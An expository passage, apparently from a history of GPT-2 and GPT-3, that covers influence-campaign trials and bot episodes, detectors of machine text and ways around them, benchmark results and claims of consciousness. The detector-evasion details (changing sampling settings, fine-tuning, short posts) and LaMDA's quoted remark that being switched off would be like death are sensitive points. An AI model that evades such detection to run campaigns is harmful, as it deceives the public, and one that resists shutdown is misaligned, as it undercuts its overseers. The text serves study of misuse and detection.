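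Weiss read 2,082 of the generated comments and kept the 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. That is 48%, very close to the rate OpenAI had reported for the full model. A program running on an old laptop submitted the comments to the government's website over four days. The site began blocking the laptop after 897 comments, but accepted the rest from other internet addresses. By the end, GPT-2 had written 55% of the comments in the consultation. Weiss then identified the GPT-2 comments to the agency and withdrew them.

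Weiss also recruited people online to tell the generated comments from ones written by the public. The 108 who passed a preliminary test with more obvious examples classified the generated comments correctly 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The trial shows that even the weakest GPT-2 could do one of the jobs that worried OpenAI, at least with a person choosing the output. The task suited the model because the comments were short and on one subject, and there were thousands of examples to learn from. But the model was hardly necessary for a campaign of this size. At Musser's estimate of $0.44 a post, paying people to write 1,001 comments would have cost about $440.

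People had also run large campaigns without language models. The 2017 net neutrality consultation that Zelikman cited received 22 million comments, and researchers thought only about 800,000 of them were likely to be unique and authentic. Simple programs had produced most of the others by swapping synonyms in and out of fixed sentences, and GPT-2 mainly added the ability to produce more varied text.

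### Extremist text with and without further training

For some kinds of propaganda, controlling what the model wrote was a bigger obstacle than cost. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings in 2019, with the mixed results already described. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) reports that the training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer. But everything the resulting models wrote sounded like a manifesto, and a model trained on one ideology couldn't easily switch to another.

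McGuffie and Newhouse found that GPT-3 could imitate an extremist style and viewpoint from a few examples in the request, without further training. It could write manifestos and forum discussions with several participants, and it could write in Russian. It had also learned a good deal about particular extremist groups and conspiracy theories. It answered factual questions about them fairly accurately, but after a few slanted examples it answered the same questions as a believer would.

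The researchers took their samples from the first or second attempt at each request. Such samples are better evidence of reliability than hand-picked ones, but weaker evidence than a measured success rate. The results suggest that controlling the output had become much easier for anyone with access to GPT-3.

The remaining obstacle to misuse was access to GPT-3. McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried mainly about unregulated copies of the model. Their evidence is mostly sample texts, which show what GPT-3 could write but not whether such texts would have drawn anyone into an extremist group.

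### Software that recognised generated text

Cheap propaganda would be less of a problem if software could find and remove it. For the full release of GPT-2 in November 2019, OpenAI trained a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, another language model, on GPT-2's output and real web pages. Solaiman and colleagues report that it was about 95% accurate at telling the full GPT-2's text from real text. Half of the test passages were real, so guessing would have scored 50%.

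The accuracy of OpenAI's detector depended on the text it was trained on. One version was trained on text generated by choosing each word from the 40 most likely. It was about 99% accurate on text generated the same way, but only about 50% accurate on text that drew from the whole vocabulary. A propagandist could therefore have evaded that version by changing one setting.

OpenAI remedied this by training another version on text from nucleus sampling, which picks each word from the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities reach a chosen total. When the training text came from the full GPT-2, this version scored at least 94% on all three kinds of text.

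Text from fine-tuned models was harder to detect. An earlier, simpler detector was only 76% accurate on the output of a GPT-2 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Short texts were also harder to detect. Even the better detector needed about 70 words to reach 90% accuracy, and most tweets are shorter.

A detector with 95% accuracy is also less useful when generated text is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a website are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It will flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 posts by people. About five in six flagged posts would be by people, so the website couldn't safely delete flagged posts automatically.

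The Middlebury researchers found a more promising use for an imperfect detector in investigating whole networks of accounts. They tested the detector that came with Grover, the fake-news generator, on their fine-tuned GPT-2 models. It missed most of the generated text but almost never flagged text written by people. They argued that with so few false alarms, investigators would have good reason to be suspicious if a detector flagged even 1% or 2% of a network's posts.

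Detectors also went out of date as models changed. Hanley and Durumeric (2023) found in *Machine-Made Media* that OpenAI's GPT-2 detector recognised only about 5% of news articles written by a GPT-3.5 model. The newer text was still detectable, but only by someone who had examples of it. Their own detector, trained on articles from 19 models including that one, recognised 99%.

Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to rely heavily on clues other than the text itself, such as how fast an account posts and which accounts share an IP address. A better language model doesn't remove these clues, because they don't depend on the quality of the writing.

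### The record up to ChatGPT

OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 worked best for the lower two of its three tiers of potential abusers, curious amateurs and moderately skilled programmers. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums, a few of whom announced explicit plans, but found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

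The researchers foresaw that this might change if somebody built an easy interface for GPT-2. They pointed to other technologies that unskilled people had begun to abuse once they were easy to use, such as deepfake videos after an app for making them appeared. The researchers considered this a substantial threat but couldn't predict when it would arrive.

A small example came in autumn 2020, when an account called thegentlemetre posted about once a minute on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that this went on for more than a week. The text came from Philosopher AI, a developer's app built on GPT-3, and whoever ran the bot appears to have collected the app's answers automatically. The posts stopped after the developer fixed the app's protection against bots.

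Many of the posts were harmless stories. Others promoted conspiracy theories, and one replied to a request for advice from people who had once been suicidal. In that post, the bot claimed that its parents and teachers had kept it alive. The post received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies. The bot's speed was the main giveaway. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* quotes a user who wondered how anyone could write so many long, deep posts so quickly.

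The Reddit episode weakens the argument that every GPT-3 operation needed a human filter, since the bot seems to have posted without one and still attracted sincere replies. It also shows that, although OpenAI had reviewed applications for access, somebody could still misuse the model through another person's app.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) provides the best evidence on what people tried to do with GPT-3. Over nearly two years, the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with Codex, for malicious software. The misuse it found was much more varied, and some kinds were more common than it had expected. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

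OpenAI had also expected misuse to involve long texts, because past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. It therefore limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, but a pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short texts, such as comments that draw attention to misleading material elsewhere, could be the greater risk.

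OpenAI's 2019 list included spam, but the company was wrong about which kinds of misuse would dominate. OpenAI designed its detection system first for political content, so a focus on spam is unlikely to explain why it found so much. But OpenAI didn't say how many users it had or how many of the cases involved politics. "Hundreds" could therefore be a tiny share of its customers, and it includes only the people OpenAI caught.

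The largest public demonstration before ChatGPT didn't use OpenAI's service. *This breaches every principle of human research ethics* (Mellor, 2022) describes how Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning expert with a YouTube channel, trained a language model on 134.5 million posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for racism and conspiracy theories. Ten bots running the model then posted 30,000 messages over two 24-hour periods, making up about 10% of the board's posts.

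Some users suspected a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a team of people. A large number of empty messages exposed the bots. Real users often post pictures without text, and the bots imitated these posts but couldn't add the pictures, so the messages were empty. People had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face restricted access.

By mid-2022, one person could flood a busy forum with automated posts. The board was an unusually easy target, because its users expect abuse and nonsense and may not notice incoherent posts. Researchers condemned Kilcher's experiment for exposing people to abusive posts without their consent. Kilcher asked critics for a specific example of harm and said he hadn't received one.

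### How much the lack of evidence counts

None of these cases is a government propaganda campaign, the misuse that Howard and many others feared most. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed one.

Finding no misuse on public forums is good evidence that amateurs are not misusing a model, but almost no evidence that a government isn't. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that amateurs are misusing the model and a separate 50% chance that a government is. Monitoring the forums would reveal the amateurs 80% of the time, because they ask one another for help, but would reveal the government only 5% of the time. If the investigator finds nothing, the chance of amateur misuse falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%, while the chance of government misuse falls only to 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or about 49%.

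Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They also wrote that they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They didn't say which governments or why, and the experiments might have been defensive, but they show that states were interested.

After 2019, OpenAI had two better sources of information about misuse. The threat analysts it consulted for the GPT-3 paper had seen no change in state-backed groups' operations, and from June 2020 it could inspect requests to GPT-3 on its own servers. But it could not see what people did with GPT-2 or other models on their own computers, and a careful state agency would have had good reason to choose such models.

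Researchers have since searched old articles and posts for machine-generated text. Hanley and Durumeric ran their detector on 15 million articles from news websites. Among articles from January 2022, it flagged 0.39% on sites known for misinformation and 0.88% on mainstream sites, some of which had used automatic writing for financial and sports reports for years. *Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used software to check a collection of social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined, and the software flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021.

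Figures this low could consist entirely of false positives. When Macko and colleagues tested their method on text known to be human-written, it wrongly flagged between 0.25% and 5.8% of it, depending on the collection. The method also missed up to half of the generated text in some tests. The results therefore can't show whether there was a little machine-written disinformation in 2021 or none.

Both methods help rule out widespread misuse before ChatGPT. They found clear increases after it appeared, so they would probably have detected an earlier increase of similar size. They could still have missed a small campaign, or one whose staff edited the model's drafts.

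Even if states mostly ignored the early models, the models could still have been useful to them. Musser suggests several reasons why propagandists might pass up a cheaper method. Some governments spread the work among many officials, none of whom would gain much from investing in new tools, and a department whose budget depends on its number of staff has little reason to replace employees. Deepfake images and videos also remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology was developed. Musser thinks propagandists may respond more when tools become easier to use than when they become more capable.

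## Knowledge, reasoning and claims of superhuman ability

A model can produce spam without reasoning well, but an AI system would need to reason well to surpass people. In the summer of 2020, some users were already looking for signs of self-awareness in GPT-3, while critics insisted that it only recombined familiar text. Researchers tested its knowledge and reasoning more soberly, with arithmetic, exam questions and competition mathematics. Its scores ranged from above the average college applicant's to barely above zero.

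### Sums, anagrams and analogies

Brown and colleagues wanted to test GPT-3 on problems that were unlikely to be in its training text. For arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems of each kind, wrote them as questions in plain English and gave GPT-3 some worked examples first.

| Problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
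| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition or subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition or subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

The researchers didn't test people, but an adult with pencil and paper or a basic calculator would get nearly all of these right. The scores are interesting because nobody had trained GPT-3 to do arithmetic. It might have memorised the answers, so the researchers searched its training text for the three-digit problems. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

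GPT-3 had learned something about how to add, but not the method children learn, which works for numbers of any length. Size made a great difference. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters solved the two-digit problems only about half the time and every other kind less than 10% of the time.

The researchers also gave GPT-3 scrambled words to restore, with 100 examples of each task. It solved 38.6% of the words with rotated letters, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". It solved 40.2% of anagrams in which the first two and last two letters stayed in place, but only 15.1% when just the first and last did. It could almost never read a word backwards, which any literate person can do. GPT-3 is at a disadvantage because it processes tokens rather than letters, so it must learn how each token is spelled. It could rarely do any of these tasks with an instruction and no examples, which suggests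 that it was learning them from the examples.

GPT-3 compared best with people on 374 analogy questions of the kind that the SAT, an American college entrance exam, included until 2005. Each question gives a pair of words and five other pairs, one of which is related in the same way. For example, "audacious" is to "boldness" as "sanctimonious" is to "hypocrisy". GPT-3 scored 65.2% when shown several solved examples, 59.1% with one and 53.7% with none. College applicants averaged 57%, and guessing would score 20%.

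GPT-3 beat the average applicant only when it was given examples first. The comparison still seems fair, since many applicants would have practised. But the questions depend heavily on vocabulary, and GPT-3's training text contained far more words than any teenager has read. The result is good evidence that GPT-3 could apply a relationship to new pairs of words, but only weak evidence of any other reasoning ability.

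### Comparing sentences

GPT-3 did surprisingly badly when it had to compare two pieces of text. In one test, it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4%, where random guessing would score 50%, and the researchers couldn't improve this much by rewording the question. A model fine-tuned for the task scored 76.1%. In another test, it had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about the same as random guessing. In the last of the test's three rounds, the full model scored almost halfway between random guessing and the best specialised system.

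Other results were closer to human level. GPT-3 came within three points of people on a test of conversational questions about a passage. It chose the sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions 79.3% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. It scored 77.7% on a hard set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, and people scored 94%. But it got 46.8% right on reading questions from high school English exams, about half the score of the best fine-tuned model.

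Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design partly explained its difficulty comparing two sentences. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing in the second sentence can affect how it represents the first. A model that processes text in both directions might compare sentences better.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists limits beyond the model's scores on particular tests. Training treats every word as equally important to predict, although some matter much more than others. GPT-3 only makes predictions, while a useful assistant has to take actions towards a goal. It has no experience of the physical world, and it needed far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. It was also unclear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from examples or recognised tasks it had met in training. The answer might vary by task, since unscrambling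 words seemed closer to learning and translation closer to recognition.

For these reasons, OpenAI's researchers expected that just making models bigger would eventually stop working. They suggested training on human judgements as one remedy, a method OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. They were therefore publishing a fairly modest account of GPT-3's reasoning while warning about the fake news it could produce.

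### An exam in 57 subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 on a much broader exam, now usually called MMLU. Its nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Many come from practice papers for real exams. One law question concerns a salesman who ignores a "no salesmen" sign and is injured by explosives that a hermit has buried in the driveway.

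Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the three smaller versions that the researchers tested did no better than guessing.

On the same test, online workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based on strong candidates' results in the real exams where available and educated guesses elsewhere. GPT-3 scored higher than ordinary people answering outside their fields, but its score was only about 29% of the way from random guessing to the expert estimate. That estimate represents a panel of specialists, since nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects.

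GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 learned facts more readily than procedures. When they had it complete a sentence about the order of operations in arithmetic, it correctly listed parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on, but it then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

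GPT-3's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. In some subjects, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. A student or doctor using the model could not have relied on its confidence to decide which answers to check.

According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the best models passed the estimated expert score on MMLU in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached 91.8%, and by 2026 the test was too easy to distinguish between them.

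### When larger models were less truthful

Larger models did better on most tests. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for an exception in *TruthfulQA*, for which they wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition, a conspiracy theory or a common mistake. A model that imitates human writing should repeat such mistakes, and a better imitator should repeat more of them.

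Four sizes of GPT-3 showed the pattern when asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The next defined a mirror and added that you can't see anything if you smash it. The third said the mirror would break into a million pieces, and the full GPT-3 said you would have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues found that larger models tended to be less truthful in several model families. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions worded the same way, so the phrasing probably didn't cause their lower truthfulness.

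With instructions that encouraged accuracy, GPT-3 avoided false statements in 58% of its answers. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, did so in 94%. Counting "no comment" as truthful raised both figures. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

TruthfulQA exaggerates how often GPT-3 was wrong in normal use. The researchers chose just over half the questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. The test is better evidence that GPT-3 repeated popular misconceptions, which matters for the warnings about misuse. A model that repeats misconceptions fluently would be useful to someone spreading them and would mislead someone who trusted it for medical advice.

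By 2026 even a high score on the test was weak evidence that a model was truthful. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple program that picks the true answer from two options 68.9% of the time without being given the question, mainly by checking for negative wording.

### Competition mathematics

GPT-3 also did very badly on problems from high school mathematics competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems that usually require some insight as well as calculation. GPT-3 solved 5.2% of the test problems. The much smaller GPT-2 solved 6.9%, but only after further training on millions of mathematics exercises.

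For comparison, six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The sample is tiny, but the gap between any of these students and GPT-3 is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers concluded that larger models wouldn't solve the problem. If the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to match the student who disliked mathematics. That is more than 500 billion trillion times as many as GPT-3 has. They thought large gains would require new methods.

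The prediction that size alone would not be enough was right, but the gains came quickly. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o1 solved almost all the competition problems in December 2024. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so by 2026 problems of this kind were far too easy for the best models.

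### Better than people at guessing the next word

The early models were already superhuman at one task, next-token prediction, which was what OpenAI had trained them to do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where people could try the same task. Participants saw part of a web page and guessed the next token. The site then showed them the correct token, and they guessed the one after it.

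"Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction" reports a test in which 60 people guessed the next token, a word or part of a word, in a passage of text. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material. Even a model with only 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, was more accurate than every player. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the difference came from the awkward way the models divide text into tokens. When the researchers counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably, but people were still behind.

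Counting correct first guesses ignores how much probability a model gives to the alternatives. Perplexity, the score that researchers used to compare GPT-2 with earlier models, takes this into account. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to the word that actually came next, the penalty for that word is −log₂ p. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 point, 1/4 costs 2, and 1/8 costs 3. With L as the average penalty over the whole text,

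perplexity = 2ᴸ

Here is an invented example with two forecasters and a text of three words.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first word | 1/2 (penalty 1) | 1/2 (penalty 1) |
| Probability given to the second word | 1/8 (penalty 3) | 1/2 (penalty 1) |
| Probability given to the third word | 1/32 (penalty 5) | 1/1,024 (penalty 10) |
| Average penalty | 3 | 4 |
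| Perplexity | 2³ = 8 | 2⁴ = 16 |

Forecaster A had a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely options for each word. Forecaster B gave the first two words at least as much probability as A did, but almost ruled out the third and finished with a perplexity of 16. A good score therefore requires avoiding overconfidence as well as guessing well.

People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity indirectly. They showed 54 people a passage and two tokens, one from the original text and one that the smallest GPT-2 had produced. Participants estimated how likely each token was to be the original, and the researchers combined these answers into an overall score, which was worse than the smallest GPT-2's.

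This second result is less certain. Players could choose from only 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. The researchers acknowledged that people may have lost partly because they're bad at judging probabilities, rather than at language. The count of correct guesses doesn't have this problem, and people lost on that measure too.

People had earlier believed that humans were better than language models at predicting text. A 2020 presentation on GPT-3 put human perplexity at about 12, far better than GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the figure of 12 to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The study had estimated the human score by extending a curve well beyond its data.

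GPT-3 was much better than people at predicting text but couldn't multiply two-digit numbers reliably. The two abilities can differ because predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge that has little to do with writing or reasoning well. In one passage from the game, a news story from Maggie Valley mentions the marketing director "for the", and the player has to choose whether "Prairie" or "Hay" comes next. Somebody who knows that Maggie Valley is in Haywood County, North Carolina, would choose "Hay". Web pages contain millions of details like this, and no person could remember as many of them as GPT-3 did.

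Writing also differs from prediction because a writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor needs accurate odds for every way someone might have continued it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict text better than people and still be poor at planning. For instance, a mathematical proof may depend on a few crucial steps among hundreds of easily predicted words, so GPT-3 could predict well on average while getting every crucial step wrong.

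### Claims of general intelligence and consciousness

OpenAI did not present GPT-3 as generally intelligent or conscious, and the model fell far short of the definition of general intelligence in the company's charter. The best-known claims that went further came from three people, two of whom worked for companies that built large language models.

In July 2020, David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University known for his work on consciousness, wrote on the philosophy website Daily Nous that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence", because it could do many different tasks and pick up new ones from a few examples. Earlier AI systems had mostly excelled at one thing, such as chess. Chalmers, who had no part in building GPT-3, also wrote that he was open to the idea that a worm with 302 neurons is conscious, and therefore that GPT-3 is too. He expected that any consciousness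 it had would be much simpler than a person's.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor replied in the same collection that GPT-3 lacked understanding. She argued that understanding is the sustained work of connecting and repairing one's beliefs about the world, rather than a single clever performance. GPT-3's failure to apply the order of operations just after listing it illustrates her point well. Still, the test results support Chalmers's modest claim about breadth. Without retraining, the same model did analogies, sums and exam questions in dozens of subjects. Chalmers was right to write only of "hints", because the model was mediocre or worse at most of these tasks.

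Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, wrote on Twitter in February 2022 that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He didn't name a model or give a reason. Yann LeCun of Meta flatly disagreed, and thought consciousness would require a kind of design that no current network had. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and DeepMind, joked that they may be slightly conscious in the same sense that a large field of wheat may be slightly pasta.

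Sam Altman then praised his chief scientist's openness and contrasted it with LeCun's certainty. Altman supported asking whether OpenAI's models were conscious, but OpenAI did not claim that they were. People outside the company could easily miss the difference, because its most senior scientist had raised the idea and its chief executive had defended him.

The most famous claim came in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, told the Washington Post that he believed Google's conversation model LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to feel. He had begun talking to it in autumn 2021 to check whether it used hateful or discriminatory language. In the conversations he published, LaMDA's replies included statements that it was aware of its own existence and that being switched off would be like death.

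A Google spokesman said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded". Google had an obvious interest in denying that it owned a sentient being, so its denial proves little by itself.

The transcript is a better reason to doubt Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. He and a colleague joined several conversations into one and edited some of their own questions. They also told LaMDA that they assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Google had trained LaMDA to give replies that raters found sensible, specific and interesting, so it could be expected to go along with such a question. In 2021 Google had demonstrated LaMDA speaking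 as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

A language model's statements about its own nature are weak evidence, because it learned to discuss AI from human writing, including science fiction. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences follow, it named the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories.

None of this proves that LaMDA felt nothing, since researchers have no agreed test for consciousness. In a lecture in late November 2022, Chalmers concluded that the language models of the time were probably not conscious. He pointed out that they lacked senses, lasting memory and unified goals, but thought later systems might well have all three.

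## Whether poor questioning hid what the models could do

A wrong answer from GPT-3 could mean that the model lacked an ability, or that the tester had worded the question badly. Users began arguing about this within weeks of getting access in the summer of 2020. Critics collected absurd answers, and enthusiasts got sensible ones by changing the text before the question. If better prompts worked regularly, the early models were more capable than many of their test scores suggested.

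### Nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) looked for questions that would show GPT-3 to be a machine. He used the prompt that OpenAI suggested for question answering, which consists of five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 handled obscure trivia and most of his commonsense questions well, though it rated a pencil heavier than a toaster. But it answered that the sun has one eye, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

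Nick Cammarata of OpenAI blamed the prompt. Every example in it paired a sensible question with a confident answer, so another confident answer was the most likely continuation. He added two examples and an introduction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then gave that reply to some of Lacker's nonsense questions.

Cammarata hadn't tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested a longer version of his prompt on 51 new questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and to only 7 of the 36 sensible ones. Five of those seven were about information it was unlikely to have, such as the password to somebody's email account. Sabeti also found that GPT-3 dismissed the reasonable question of why Hawaii has so many rainbows, because the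 prompt's examples included the nonsense question about rainbows and Hawaii.

The dispute resumed in 2022 with *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In response, Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suggested that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. When he asked the odd but meaningful question of whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, GPT-3 replied "Yo be real". It also answered "I don't know" when asked whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance but was unreliable. That seems right for Sabeti's results as well, so the ability that Lacker's prompt had hidden was a crude one.

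### Grape juice

Two years earlier, Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a broader case against GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review. They printed six passages that GPT-3 had continued badly. GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story about a thirsty person who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into their cranberry juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drinks it.

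Marcus and Davis also tried rewording their own example. When they presented the story as a question about dangerous mixtures, with "dangerous" and "safe" as the options, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". But they argued that a user can't know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. They didn't mention that one correct choice between two options is weak evidence of knowledge, since guessing would be right half the time.

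The article's six failures are also weak evidence, because of how Marcus and Davis selected them. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 results: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers that they considered flawed. It calls these totals "essentially meaningless" because Marcus and Davis had designed the questions to be hard and had dropped any that AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, answered sensibly.

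Critics can cherry-pick too. Most prompts in the list appear twice, with different sampling settings, and for two of the six failures printed in the article, the other run had succeeded. In one of these, the article shows GPT-3 getting a wide dining table through a doorway by sawing the door in half, while in the other run it suggests taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

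The full list also contains better evidence for their argument than the article does. They ran the cranberry juice story with several other liquids. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely word, the drinker ended up in hospital after bleach or suntan lotion but died after grape juice. An ominous ending is natural for a story that mentions an untested drink and a blocked nose, but nothing in the wording makes grape juice deadlier than bleach. GPT-3 may have contained information about which liquids are poisonous, but that information wasn't guiding the story.

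### What a failure can prove

Gwern, the essayist who had complained about researchers' lack of interest in GPT-3, argued against such tests in a tweet quoted in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings nearly always worked eventually.

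Even GPT-3's developers could miss one of its abilities. They found that it did no better than chance on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, but Gwern later reported that better prompting could raise the score above 70%.

The first half of the principle needs a qualification, because a success proves little if the user tried many times, offered only two options or included the answer in the prompt. The second half is true because nobody can try every prompt, but repeated failures can still be good evidence that an ability is missing. Suppose a skilled user's prompt would reveal an ability 30% of the time if the model had it. If the model did have it, ten independent prompts would all fail only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), so ten failures would be a strong sign that it didn't. Lacker asked dozens of questions, but all with the same prompt, so the failures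 weren't independent.

The probabilities a model gives to possible answers can be much better evidence that it lacks an ability than a wrong answer is. Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of telling whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost equal probabilities, however many examples the prompt contained. If it had been learning the task, the probability of the correct answer should have risen at least a little as examples were added. This doesn't rule out that another prompt would work.

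An ability that thousands of users can't find in two years is of little use to a spammer, so assessing the warnings about misuse doesn't require proof that the ability is completely absent. A hidden ability matters more for long-term warnings, because somebody may later discover a simple way to bring it out, as researchers did for arithmetic in early 2022.

### Asking for the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more.

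The ordinary prompt begins with a solved example about tennis balls that gives only the answer, 11. The model copies this format and immediately gives the wrong answer, 27. In the other prompt, the same example includes the working: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model now writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

A language model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token. To answer immediately, it has to do the subtraction and the addition in a single prediction. Once it has written "3", that number is part of the text, and the model only has to add 6 in the next prediction.

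Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the improvement, using two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. Having the model write a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra computation without any reasoning steps, worked no better than the ordinary prompt. Neither did putting the reasoning steps after the answer. So the improvement seems to depend on the content of the steps and on the model writing them before the answer.

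Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked for the final answer. The table shows their results on MultiArith, a set of short, multi-step arithmetic problems. The last column is for text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model.

| Prompt | Full GPT-2 | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
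|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3% | 3% | 18% |
| Eight examples with answers only | Not reported | 8% | 34% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 2% | 19% | 79% |
| Eight examples with working | Not reported | 44% | 93% |

These are very large differences for models whose parameters hadn't changed. GSM8K is a harder set of school word problems. A typical one has someone score 4 points in one half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the other, and asks for the total. On this set, text-davinci-002 scored 10% with the question alone, 41% with the phrase, and 49% with eight worked examples.

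When text-davinci-002 gave the right answer, its working was usually sound. Kojima and colleagues read 50 of its correct solutions and found mistakes in only 6%. In some wrong solutions, the model had reached the right answer but kept going. In a problem about a restaurant where children eat free, it correctly calculated a bill of $35, then added the number of children and answered $43.

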